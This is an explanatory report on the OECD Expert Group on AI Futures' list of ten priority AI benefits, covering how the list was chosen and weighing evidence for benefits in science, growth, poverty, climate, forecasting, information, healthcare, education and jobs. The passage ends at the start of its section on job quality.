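# The ten priority benefits of AI identified by the OECD Expert Group on AI Futures

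## How the expert group chose its ten benefits

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an international organisation of 38 member countries that promotes policies for economic and social well-being. On 14 November 2024 it published a policy paper on the medium- and long-term effects of artificial intelligence (AI). In the OECD's *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* (2024), ten priority benefits stand beside ten priority risks and ten policy priorities. The OECD's *AI’s potential futures*, an article that summarises the paper, gives the benefits as:

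1. Accelerated scientific breakthroughs
2. Economic growth and productivity
3. Poverty and inequality reduction
4. Addressing global challenges, such as mitigating climate change
5. Enhanced decision-making and forecasting
6. Improved information production and distribution
7. Revolutionised healthcare and education
8. Better job quality
9. Empowered citizens and civil society
10. Transparent and accountable institutions

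The wording varies slightly between OECD texts. For example, the paper's abstract uses "better sense-making and forecasting" for item 5 in the article.

The list grew out of a survey of a panel of specialists on how much governments should focus on each item, so it is not a forecast of the ten best things AI will do.

### The panel

The OECD Expert Group on AI Futures first met on 13 July 2023. The OECD.AI Policy Observatory, which analyses AI policy, runs it jointly with the OECD's Strategic Foresight Unit. Strategic foresight is planning that explores several plausible futures instead of predicting one.

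The group has three co-chairs. Stuart Russell is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley and directs its Centre for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence. Francesca Rossi leads IBM's work on AI ethics. Michael Schönstein, a German official, worked at the federal labour ministry when the group began and had moved to the Federal Chancellery by September 2023.

The expert group started with 54 members from at least 21 countries, about a third of them women, according to the OECD. By June 2024 it had more than 65. People from OpenAI, DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft attended the first meeting, along with officials from Britain, Japan, Israel and the European Commission. Academics such as Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and civil society organisations including Access Now and the World Privacy Forum also took part.

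In their July 2023 announcement for the OECD, the co-chairs described spending several months with OECD staff assembling a membership that varied in gender, geography, expertise and position on current AI debates. This is a sensible way to build a discussion group, but the members are not a random sample, so an average of their ratings describes this panel, not AI experts at large.

The group also has no formal power. In its concept note, the OECD placed the group in a network that advises "in an informal capacity". The official body for AI policy is the Working Party on Artificial Intelligence Governance (AIGO), which sits under a committee of delegates from member and partner countries.

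### From six benefits to 21, and back to ten

The July 2023 announcement included a table of six potential benefits, which the co-chairs presented as just a few of those under analysis. Each of the six has a clear counterpart among the final ten. The pairing below is based only on the wording.

| July 2023 announcement | Item in the 2024 list |
|---|---|
| Transform scientific and innovation processes | 1. Accelerated scientific breakthroughs |
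| Reduce or eliminate inequality and poverty | 3. Poverty and inequality reduction |
| Help understand and address complex issues (e.g., climate change) | 4. Addressing global challenges, such as mitigating climate change |
| Aid sense-making and coordinated decision-making at a global scale | 5. Enhanced decision-making and forecasting |
| Strengthen and personalise education systems | 7. Revolutionised healthcare and education |
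| More fulfilling and less tedious or dangerous jobs | 8. Better job quality |

The later list is somewhat less ambitious than the first table. It no longer includes eliminating poverty, and item 5 no longer mentions coordinating decisions across the whole world. Education is now paired with healthcare. Four items on the list have no counterpart in the table: growth and productivity, information, empowered citizens, and accountable institutions. The absence of economic growth from the table is a little surprising, since it is one of the benefits governments mention most readily.

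A much longer list came between the table and the final ten. OECD staff compiled it from their own research and from earlier expert events, which began with a roundtable with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in January 2022, according to the OECD's *AI Futures* page. Members then checked the list and added to it in an online brainstorming exercise. The finished list had 131 items: 43 risks, 21 benefits and 67 "solutions", meaning policies and other responses. The OECD put all 131 to the members in a survey that opened in August 2023.

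The totals had changed slightly by June 2024, when Rossi told the group's fifth meeting that it had identified 21 benefits, 38 risks and 66 policy options, 125 items in all. The OECD's summary of the meeting doesn't explain why there were five fewer risks and one fewer policy option. But it gives the clearest account of how the lists were cut to ten: the draft report prioritised the "top 10 most important items" in each category.

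Because the group took ten items from each list, a benefit could become a "priority" much more easily than a risk or a policy option. The ten chosen items made up 48% of the 21 benefits, 26% of the 38 risks and 15% of the 66 policy options. A benefit could be chosen even if members ranked it near the middle of its list, a position too low for a policy option to be chosen.

### What the members scored

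Members gave each item two ratings from 0 to 10. The first was for importance, and the OECD phrased the question as "how important is it that governments focus on this item?" Members had to weigh both the size of the possible impact and its probability. The OECD fixed the meaning of the even numbers:

- 0: in no way important for governments and the international community
- 2: of marginal importance
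- 4: somewhat important
- 6: important, but not among the most important issues
- 8: among the most important issues
- 10: the most important issue

The second rating was for actionability. Members had to assume that the political will existed and judge what a group of like-minded countries could achieve, preferably over the next 10 to 20 years. A 0 meant that governments had no meaningful way to help bring the benefit about, even together. A 5 meant that they had some influence, but that success might be partial or uncertain, or might take unusually large resources or a high level of global collaboration. A 10 meant that these governments could almost certainly realise the benefit by their own actions.

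"Priority" therefore refers to how much governments need to focus on a benefit, rather than how large it is. Suppose firms buy AI tools that make routine office work much faster, without any encouragement. A member could think this gain enormous and still rate it 3, because governments don't need to focus on it. The same member might give an 8 to a smaller benefit, such as tutoring for pupils whose families can't pay for it, because it won't happen without public money.

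The instructions only partly supported that reading, though. Members were told to consider size and probability, but were not told to subtract what would happen anyway. A member who multiplied size by probability would have scored the office tools very high. Both readings are reasonable, and the averages may well mix them. Growth and productivity made the final ten even though private firms have strong reasons to pursue them, which is at least consistent with some members rating sheer size.

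The OECD then plotted the items on a chart with four quadrants, using importance as one axis and actionability as the other. It called items high on both "low-hanging fruit", later changed to "policy opportunities". Items with high importance and low actionability needed "dedicated attention", later changed to "heightened attention". Items that governments could easily achieve but that mattered less were "nice to haves". The rest were "not worth it", later changed to "not high priority".

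If Rossi's phrase describes the whole selection rule, actionability played no part in choosing the ten. A benefit could then be a priority even if governments had little idea how to produce it. The OECD did use both importance and actionability in September 2023, when it sketched desirable futures (descriptions of good outcomes to guide policy) for the group's scenario exercises. It started with the top 20% of items by importance and kept those in the upper half for actionability. One of the resulting futures was an "empowered public with strong democratic and civil society oversight", which seems to resemble items 9 and 10. It is unclear whether that exercise influenced the final list.

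Averages hide disagreement, so the OECD also calculated a measure of variance for every item. For example, two imaginary benefits with five ratings each would both average 8.4 if one received 9, 8, 9, 8 and 8 and the other received 10, 10, 10, 6 and 6. They would sit at the same height on the chart, but their variance, the average squared distance from the mean, would be 0.24 for the first and 3.84 for the second. On the rating scale, these scores mean that all five people put the first benefit among the most important issues for governments. Three people think the second is the most important issue of all, while two would leave it out of the top group.

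The real survey did show splits of this kind, at least among the risks. *The future of artificial intelligence* (2024), a chapter of the OECD's Digital Economy Outlook, reports that some respondents rated the loss of human control over AI among the most important risks, while others rated it among the least important. The chapter reports no comparable split over a benefit.

### What members thought of the survey

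Members discussed early results in September 2023. The OECD recorded general approval of the design, along with several criticisms. These are unattributed because the meeting ran under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it.

Some members found the survey too long and suggested shortening it before sharing it with a wider audience. The summary records no reply to this suggestion. A full response required 262 ratings, two for each of the 131 items, and members probably didn't give them all the same care.

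Others worried that readers would mistake low actionability for low priority, when it only means that action would be hard. The secretariat, the OECD's permanent staff, agreed to make this clear in later reports.

A more basic objection was that the survey covered AI's impact in some depth but hardly addressed its speed. Members argued that the same change is easier to manage when it happens gradually, because people and institutions have time to respond. The secretariat answered that it would run forecasting exercises with more attention to time horizons. By June 2024 it was preparing one with the forecasting company Hypermind, to compare the group's probability estimates for future benefits and risks with those of "superforecasters", people with a good record at such predictions who need not know much about AI. That exercise could help check the probabilities included in the importance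 ratings, but it would not separate size from government need.

Two further criticisms matter particularly for the benefits. Some members wanted funding and adoption scored separately, because actionability combined funding with feasibility and didn't explicitly mention uptake by cities, businesses and communities. This seems a fair complaint, since a medical tool that no hospital uses benefits nobody, but the summary includes no response to it. Members also suspected that people favour ideas they already know, and suggested this might explain why risks had scored somewhat higher than benefits. The secretariat responded by moving later work towards hypothetical scenarios, to make the discussion more concrete.

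The ratings behind the ten benefits date from 2023, and some members also proposed repeating the survey later to see whether opinions had changed. The secretariat promised only to consider it. In 2025 the group turned to other work. The OECD (2025) summary of its March meeting covers scenarios for future AI capabilities and a study of AI agents, which are systems that can act with some autonomy.

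### From ratings to a published report

In June 2024 Rossi asked members for comments on the draft. The secretariat would incorporate the comments, and AIGO would then review the draft before publication. Members' ratings were so one input among several, and in its abstract the OECD describes the report only as "informed by insights from the Expert Group". The finished paper is 71 pages long and is No. 27 in the OECD's Artificial Intelligence Papers series. The OECD.AI article about it has a disclaimer that the opinions are the authors' own and do not necessarily reflect the official views of the OECD or its member countries. Nothing in the meeting summaries suggests that governments adopted the ten benefits as goals.

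The group met again on the day of publication. According to the OECD (2025) summary, participants asked for a clearer way to handle internal disagreement and show it in publications, and one expert suggested presenting the distribution of answers instead of a consensus. The article's list of ten benefits does not include a distribution.

Several facts that would help a reader judge the list are missing from the abstract, the article and the meeting summaries:

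- **How many members answered.** The group had 54 members shortly before the survey opened, and further responses came in after the September meeting, but there is no total. For a different survey, on risk thresholds for advanced AI, the OECD did give one (166 participants). The number matters near the cut-off. If 50 people answered, a single member who changed a rating from 8 to 3 would lower an item's average by 0.1. With 20 answers the drop would be 0.25, perhaps enough to swap the tenth and eleventh benefits.
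- **What the benefits scored.** In September 2023 the OECD held back the early figures because responses were still arriving, and promised final results in two later reports, one on milestones, benefits and risks and the other on solutions. The 2024 paper covers much of the ground planned for both. None of the documents listed above has an importance, actionability or variance figure for any benefit.
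- **Whether the order is a ranking.** The article numbers the benefits without explaining the order. The abstract picks out science, productivity and forecasting, which are items 1, 2 and 5, as examples. Someone summarising a ranking would more naturally have named the first three, but that is thin evidence. It is safer to treat the numbers as labels.
- **Which benefits dropped out.** The obvious answer is eleven, but even that is uncertain. Healthcare and education share one place among the ten, while the Digital Economy Outlook chapter treats them as separate benefits. If the survey did so too, the ten entries cover at least eleven of the original 21, and ten or fewer fell away. For the solutions, the chapter links to a public copy of the initial list. It has no such link for the benefits, so the rejected ones remain unidentified.

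## Benefits for science, growth, poverty and climate

The OECD's summary article covers each of the first four benefits in only two or three sentences and gives numbers only for growth. Most of the evidence for and against these benefits comes from other work, much of it by the OECD's own economists.

### Scientific breakthroughs

The OECD expects AI to speed up drug discovery, climate modelling and materials science, and suggests that cures for diseases and sustainable energy could follow. Its example is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. The shape helps determine what the protein does, which matters for medicine because most drug discovery starts with finding the right protein to target, according to the OECD's *Accelerating science could be the most valuable use of AI*, an article about its 2023 book on AI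 in science.

AlphaFold solved one well-defined problem, though, which is different from speeding up research as a whole. Suppose a new drug takes twelve years to reach patients, and researchers spend one of those years working out a protein's structure. A tool that gave them the structure instantly would cut the total time by about 8%, but the remaining laboratory work and clinical trials would take as long as before.

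A general speed-up would need AI to help at most stages of research, and the OECD article gives examples from several. AI can search a literature too large for anyone to read, such as the more than 100,000 papers on the coronavirus published in the first year of the pandemic. It can link findings from fields that have little contact, which is one way to find new uses for existing drugs. It can also choose experiments and run them. A robot chemist at the University of Liverpool uses its results so far to pick its next experiment from almost 100 million possibilities, and can work for days, stopping only to charge its batteries.

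The OECD article also raises the possibility that science is getting harder, with each useful discovery taking more money and time than the last. If so, some of AI's contribution will go into maintaining the current pace of discovery. A government that looked only at the number of new medicines each year might see no change and wrongly conclude that AI had done nothing.

By late 2026, some of the clearest evidence that AI can make discoveries itself comes from mathematics. On 18 October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, was ready the next day. OpenAI (October 2026) published the proof with *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. On 2 December, Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a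 set of 1980s predictions about class groups, which are objects in number theory. Radar Digital (December 2026) reported in *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* that a team of AI agents did the work with guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano, and that a computer checked the main theorems.

Less encouragingly, arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before peer review, began limiting each submitter to two papers a month on 1 October 2026. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (October 2026), its staff called the cap a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Submissions rose to 42,152 in October, according to *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, November 2026).

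The two proofs are scientific progress because mathematicians now know things they didn't know before. The submission figures only show that researchers are posting more papers, which other people then have to assess. Mathematics has an unusual advantage because a computer can check a proof in Lean without a referee. Researchers have to make and test a new battery material or cancer drug, and a drug also needs trials in patients. The proofs are therefore weaker evidence about cures and clean energy than their difficulty might suggest. The OECD's article sets no condition on this benefit, but the benefit seems to depend mainly on the capacity to test and check AI's output.

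### Economic growth and productivity

The OECD expects AI to make firms more productive by streamlining their work, particularly in data-intensive industries such as finance and logistics. Its lowest estimate is a 1% to 7% rise by 2033 in global gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the world produces in a year. Its highest is a "speculative" tenfold increase over several decades, which depends on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI system that matches or exceeds human ability across a broad range of tasks.

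Spread over ten years, a 1% gain adds about 0.1 percentage points to growth each year, and a 7% gain adds about 0.7. A tenfold rise needs total growth of about 8% a year over 30 years, or 4.7% over 50. The OECD expects the world economy to grow by 3.2% in 2026, according to Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026). At that rate, output would rise tenfold in about 73 years without any AGI. "Over decades" is therefore too vague to be much use, since it covers both an extraordinary rise over 30 years and a roughly normal one over 70.

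The OECD's article doesn't name the studies behind its three figures, but each has a likely source. The 7% matches a 2023 estimate by the bank Goldman Sachs of generative AI's effect on global GDP over ten years, which the OECD cites in its Digital Economy Outlook chapter.

The 1% may come from the economist Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), which multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. For example, if AI made 5% of all work 13% cheaper, the economy would gain 0.65%. Acemoglu's upper limit is a 0.66% rise in total factor productivity (output per combined unit of labour and capital) over ten years. Higher productivity also tends to bring more investment. *AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the OECD and Harvard's Growth Lab, allows for this by multiplying its productivity gains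 by 1.5. Multiplying Acemoglu's 0.66% by 1.5 gives 0.99%. The match suggests a connection, although Acemoglu's estimate is for the United States and the OECD's range is for the world.

The tenfold figure very probably comes from Stuart Russell, one of the expert group's co-chairs. In *If We Succeed* (2022), he calculated that the world economy would have to grow from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year for everyone to live like a person at the 88th percentile in the United States. He based the figure on a chosen standard of living rather than a forecast, and argued that general-purpose AI could make that standard achievable by using existing technology more effectively and on a larger scale. The last tenfold rise in output per person took from 1820 to 2010, an average of about 1.2% a year. Russell explicitly leaves politics and economics aside, and he expects land and perhaps raw materials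 to become relatively more expensive.

The OECD's later estimates are closer to the 1–7% range. Filippucci and colleagues calculate the productivity gain in each industry by multiplying three things:

- **The gain on a single task.** They use 30%, a cautious average from experiments in which gains ranged from 14% in customer service to 56% in coding.
- **The share of the industry's tasks that AI can help with.** This is high in finance and low in construction.
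- **The expected rise in the share of firms that use AI.** Their central scenario assumes that AI spreads about as fast as computers and the internet did.

Suppose AI can help with half of an industry's tasks, and the share of firms using it rises by 40 percentage points. The gain is then 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 6% over the decade. The economists put results like this into a model of world trade to estimate real income per person.

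| Estimate | Measure | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|
| OECD article, 1% to 7% by 2033 | World GDP | 0.1 to 0.7 |
| *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* | Total factor productivity | Under 0.1 |
| Filippucci and colleagues, slow adoption | Income per person, OECD countries | 0.03 to 0.4 |
| Filippucci and colleagues, medium adoption | Income per person, OECD countries | 0.1 to 0.95 |
| Filippucci and colleagues, fast adoption | Income per person, OECD countries | 0.2 to 1.2 |
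| OECD Economic Outlook, December 2026, in Xinhua | Productivity | 0.2 to 0.6 |

The ranges from Filippucci and colleagues run from the country that gains least to the one that gains most, so they don't measure the uncertainty of any one country's estimate. An October 2025 brief, *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies*, gives 0.2 to 0.8 points for countries such as Italy and Japan. The minimum in the 2026 paper is probably lower because the paper covers a wider set of countries, including Mexico and Colombia.

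Computers and the internet added about 1 to 1.5 percentage points a year to American labour productivity growth between 1995 and 2005. Even the fast scenario assumes no larger a gain from AI, which may be too cautious. The slow scenario counts only tasks that the language models of 2023 could speed up, and AI has improved greatly since then. The formula also leaves out the effect of AI on the speed of research, so if AI does accelerate science as claimed, these growth estimates are probably too low.

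In its December 2026 Outlook, the OECD made the gain of 0.2 to 0.6 points conditional on wider and more intensive use of AI. However, Xinhua reported that fewer than 10% of people use AI every day, and that most firms that have adopted it haven't reorganised their work around it.

The OECD credits the boom in AI investment with already supporting growth, but this effect is separate from productivity gains. Building a data centre adds to GDP in the year of construction, even if no customer ever becomes more productive by using it. The OECD's *Productivity growth in a challenging global environment* (2026) suggests only that recent productivity figures "may partly reflect emerging AI effects".

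### Poverty and inequality

Higher average income doesn't guarantee less poverty. If ten people each earn $10,000 and AI adds $5,000 that goes entirely to the one who owns the software, average income rises by 5% but the other nine gain nothing. This is why the OECD says that economic gains could contribute substantially to reducing poverty "if these gains are shared widely". It also lists worse inequality among its ten risks.

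Gains can spread through wages, taxes and public services, or through lower prices. Filippucci and colleagues rely on lower prices. They assume that competition between AI developers keeps AI cheap, so the firms that use it receive the gains and then lower their own prices. They acknowledge that this could fail if strong and lasting monopolies emerged among AI developers. Russell similarly worries that companies, elites or countries might try to hoard general-purpose AI. His $750 trillion figure assumes equal sharing, because he started from a good standard of living for everyone. An economy of that size could still leave billions of people poor if the income went to others.

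The OECD also says AI could reduce poverty more directly, by raising crop yields in developing countries or improving access to essential services. A farmer who loses less of a harvest to disease is better off even if national income doesn't rise. The article gives no estimate of how many people this could help.

The evidence on differences between countries is more discouraging. Filippucci and colleagues find that AI is likely to widen income gaps between OECD countries, because richer countries use AI more and have more of the industries it helps most, such as finance and information technology. Across the three scenarios, Mexico and Colombia gain about 0.03 to 0.2 points a year, while Luxembourg, Switzerland and the United States gain 0.4 to 1.2.

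If AI raised average income by 0.95% a year in a country where it is $50,000 and by 0.1% a year in one where it is $10,000, and nothing else changed, their average incomes after ten years would be about $55,000 and $10,100. The ratio between them would rise from 5 to 5.4. AI would have reduced poverty a little but increased inequality, although the OECD counts reducing both as one benefit.

Trade spreads some of the gains from AI between countries. When foreign firms use AI to produce more cheaply, a country that buys from them pays less. Cheaper imports account for up to half of the total gain in the OECD's Latin American and central and eastern European members. But those foreign firms also compete with the country's exporters. When the economists modelled a country that adopted no AI while every other country did, its imports became cheaper but its export earnings fell, so it wasn't necessarily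 much better off.

Firms may also learn to use AI from their foreign suppliers. If they learn a lot this way, productivity gains could triple in some Latin American OECD countries, but the economists' estimate for this scenario assumes much more learning than earlier research on innovation has found.

Domestic adoption matters more than either. If every country used AI as much as the United States does, even the countries with the smallest gains would see productivity growth rise by about 0.7 percentage points a year instead of 0.1. The economists recommend better digital infrastructure, secure energy supplies, training and low trade barriers. This result is fairly hopeful because governments can change how widely firms use AI much more easily than they can turn a manufacturing economy into a financial centre.

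India and China do not fully fit the pattern of rich countries pulling ahead. Both gain 0.4 to 1 point a year in the model, close to the American figures, and India still has many poor people. However, these results assume high AI adoption in both countries. Indonesia and South Africa gain only 0.05 to 0.25 points a year.

The study provides only limited evidence about poverty. It presents results only for OECD and G20 economies, which leaves out most of the world's poorest countries. The model also treats each country's consumers as one representative household, so it can't show whether the projected gains would reach poor families or reduce the number of people in poverty.

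### Climate change and other global challenges

The OECD lists four ways AI could help with climate change: monitoring deforestation, predicting climate patterns, modelling the effects of different policies and cutting energy use. It adds that AI could help achieve many of the Sustainable Development Goals, the United Nations' targets on matters such as hunger, health and clean water, but gives no figures for either claim.

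Three of the four uses provide information that someone still has to act on. Software can compare satellite images and flag newly cleared forest much faster than a person can. In 2022, Russell expected computers to be able to detect every object of at least 50 centimetres on Earth every day, weather permitting. But these alerts protect forests only if officials are able and willing to stop the clearing.

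Better forecasts have a similar limit, because they don't cut emissions by themselves. Climate scientists remain unsure when some changes, such as the melting of ice shelves, become irreversible, and the OECD cites this as a reason for faster research. An answer would help governments plan sea defences and set emissions targets. A model that compares a carbon tax with a subsidy for heat pumps would also cut emissions only if a government adopted the better policy.

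Energy saving is more direct, because software can adjust a building's heating or a factory's machines without a new law. But lower costs can lead to more use, which cancels part of the saving. Economists call this the rebound effect. If AI cuts the energy a factory needs for each product by 10% and the factory then makes 5% more products, its total energy use falls by only 5.5%.

The OECD acknowledges that AI also uses electricity and water and adds to carbon emissions, electronic waste and mining, but notes that standardised figures for AI alone are scarce. Better figures exist for data centres, though these include computing unrelated to AI. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's consumption, and projected about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030. Emissions from this electricity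 would rise from 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide to about 300 million in 2035 in its main scenario, and to 500 million in its fastest-growth scenario.

The IEA estimated that widespread use of existing AI applications could cut emissions by about 5% of the energy-related total in 2035. Data centres' emissions would stay below 1.5% of that total even in its fastest-growth scenario. On these figures, AI could save more than three times as much as data centres emit, which is a strong argument for the OECD's claim.

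However, the emissions savings are less certain than the rise in electricity use. Companies are already building the data centres, and the IEA's electricity projections may be too low because investment has boomed since it published them. The savings depend on factories, power grids and transport firms adopting AI widely, and the IEA saw no momentum that would ensure this. Without that momentum, it warned, the effect on emissions could be marginal even in 2035.

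## Benefits for decisions, public services, work and civic life

The OECD's summary article gives no figures for the last six benefits. Three of them overlap so much that a reader could count the same achievement three times. Enhanced decision-making and forecasting (item 5) is about how well people use information. Improved information production and distribution (item 6) is about how much reliable information exists and who can get it. Transparent and accountable institutions (item 10) is about whether anyone can check those in power.

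Suppose a city makes 200,000 payments a year and buys an AI system that compares every invoice with its contract. Turning scanned invoices into a searchable database makes more information available. If the finance department then uses the system's alerts to cancel a bad contract, it has made a better decision. But the city isn't more accountable yet, because the mayor could keep the alerts private or act only on those that embarrass a rival. Accountability requires someone outside the mayor's control, such as an auditor or a newspaper, to see the alerts and demand an answer.

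The OECD's explanation of item 10 mostly leaves out this last step. The OECD expects AI to "identify inefficiencies and ensure regulatory compliance" in government data, which would help governments manage themselves better. That is valuable, but it is closer to item 5.

### Decisions and forecasts

For item 5, the OECD argues that AI can improve policymaking, business strategy and crisis management by analysing large datasets. It is hard to test whether a decision was good, since nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. Forecasts are easier to test because they can eventually be compared with what happened.

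Metaculus, a forecasting website, has run tournaments between AI bots and professional human forecasters since 2024. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professionals answered 99 of these questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them. It formed a team of the ten bots that did best on the other questions, so that luck on the shared ones couldn't affect the selection. It then combined each team's forecasts and compared the two.

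*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores for that tournament and five others. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the humans did better.

| Tournament | Bot team's average score | Statistically clear human win |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
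| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer gap is tiny. If the two teams were equally skilled, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. However, 99 questions are too few to prove that the teams are equal. The 95% confidence interval for the spring score ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so either team could have been slightly better.

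The results also depend on choosing good bots. A team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08, far below the best ten, so a government that bought an average bot would get much worse forecasts than the headline result. Four individual professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

ForecastBench, a separate test, points in the same direction. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, superforecasters led the best language models by 0.017 points, about a year of AI progress, and the institute projected that the models would catch up in November 2026. According to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with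 superforecasters on ForecastBench*, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically level with superforecasters by July, earlier than projected.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this comparison. The company has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' forecasts, but its main objection is sound. The human forecasts date from 2024, and the forecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, although earlier research had found that teams do better. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable as the human forecasts age. The Metaculus results are stronger evidence because both teams answered the same questions in the same season.

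Neither test covers the kind of forecast that governments most need. A minister deciding whether to cut the police budget wants to know how crime would differ with and without the cut. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that when the institute tried such conditional questions about a year earlier, AI did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts Alexander interviewed thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters.

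Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Cities often hire more police when crime is already rising, so a forecaster might correctly predict that the cities that hire the most will have more crime next year. A mayor who concluded that police cause crime would be seriously mistaken. The institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game, to measure how well AI can tell causation from correlation, but it has no results yet. In the game, researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what happens.

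Forecasters also have a poor record on AI. According to Alexander, leading human and AI forecasters in summer 2026 gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, that year. AI solved one in September. One case is weak evidence, but Alexander says forecasters underestimate AI progress every year. This weakens the expert group's plan to compare its probabilities with superforecasters', since both could be too low.

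The World Economic Forum and the OECD surveyed 167 foresight practitioners in 55 countries in mid-2025 for the Forum's *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025). Two-thirds already used AI. Of those with experience of it, 43% called it essential or highly useful and 47% called it moderately useful. In the same group, 69% used it to find or group trends, 63% to develop scenarios and 60% to scan for emerging issues.

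The practitioners valued AI mainly for saving time, which 39% mentioned as a benefit, while only 7% mentioned better quality or wider scope. Most used it for simple research tasks, where the World Economic Forum puts the gain at about 10–15%. That would save two or three days on a 20-day project, which is useful but would hardly transform government.

A lack of skills could limit this benefit, especially in the public sector. Only 53% of public-sector respondents said they had the skills to use AI in their foresight work, compared with 93% in the private sector. The World Economic Forum's *What AI’s role in strategic foresight tells us about the future of thinking* (2025) also reports that practitioners complained of invented facts and shallow output, and that some feared losing their own judgement by relying on the software. These are self-reported opinions from three professional networks.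 They are fair evidence that foresight staff find AI helpful, but nobody has checked whether their organisations make better decisions as a result.

### The supply of information

For item 6, the OECD expects AI to gather data automatically, create valuable new datasets and help distribute them. It says wider access to "reliable information" can empower people. This benefit depends on reliability, because AI also makes unreliable information easier to produce.

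The best recent evidence comes from public consultations. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* analyses 50 uses of AI in 22 countries. Three of the most widespread types are translation, virtual assistants that answer participants' questions, and "sense-making", the interpretation of participants' contributions. Translation helps distribute information, since a resident who doesn't read the national language can understand a planning proposal without waiting for a human translator. Sense-making can produce new information. If 20,000 people comment on a transport plan, officials can't read every comment closely, but software can sort the comments by subject and show that 3,000 concern one dangerous junction.

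AI can also appear to add information when it is only repeating what it was given. Good Judgment points to an earlier finding that forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the prediction-market prices it had been shown, where 1 would be a perfect match. An official who checked the market and then asked the model could mistake its forecast for independent confirmation of the market price.

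Foresight practitioners told the World Economic Forum that English-language and Western sources dominate AI output and can hide early signs of change elsewhere. A health ministry using AI to watch for a new disease might therefore miss the first reports if they appear in a local language.

The evidence for item 6 is limited. Fifty examples show that governments are trying these tools, but counting uses doesn't measure whether people are better informed.

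### Healthcare and education

The OECD pairs healthcare and education because AI would improve both in the same way, by tailoring treatment to each patient and lessons to each pupil. Underserved people would benefit in particular.

The strongest recent result in medicine is in diagnosis. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a study in *Science* that compared the company's MAI-DxO system with generalist physicians. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests, which is much closer to medical practice than a multiple-choice exam. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

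The gap of 33 percentage points on typical cases is probably more important for public health than the 47-point gap on hard ones, because most patients have common conditions. But simulated patients are easier to deal with than real patients, who forget symptoms or leave out embarrassing ones. A doctor can also examine real patients, notice how they walk, phone a specialist, and start treatment before the test results arrive.

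Published hard cases also have a diagnosis to find, so they are a poor guide to how often a system raises false alarms. Suppose 1,000 people visit clinics with headaches and five have a dangerous condition. A system that catches all five but wrongly flags 5% of the others would send about 55 people for further tests, about 50 of whom wouldn't need them. A hospital would have to weigh the five early diagnoses against the cost and worry of the unnecessary tests.

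Diagnosis is also only one step towards the better health outcomes the OECD describes. In a town with no doctor, a system that diagnoses correctly 80% of the time could be a huge improvement, even if it does worse with real patients than with simulated ones. But it would help much less if the town also had no laboratory to run tests and no pharmacy to supply drugs. Trials in clinics in such towns would best test the OECD's claim about underserved people.

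In education, controlled studies suggest that the design of the software matters greatly. Kestin and colleagues (2025), in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, studied 194 physics students at Harvard. Each student took one lesson in class and another at home with an AI tutor that the researchers had built around established teaching methods. The median gain with the tutor was more than twice the gain in class, and students spent less time on the lesson. The result is impressive, particularly because the comparison was with good teaching. However, the study covered only two lessons at a highly selective university, and students took the tests soon after each lesson.

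*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey. Students given an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on maths practice problems than classmates without AI, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without it, probably because many had asked the chatbot for the answers. A version that gave hints written with teachers' help raised practice scores by 127% and largely avoided the harm, but its users did no better in the exam than students who had practised without AI.

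A school that judged either tool by homework marks would have considered it very successful. Together, the two studies support the OECD's claim only for carefully designed tutors, and evidence of lasting gains among disadvantaged pupils is still weak.

### Better jobs

Item 8 concerns the quality of jobs rather than their number. The OECD expects AI to take over repetitive and dangerous tasks, make workers more productive and leave them with more meaningful work.

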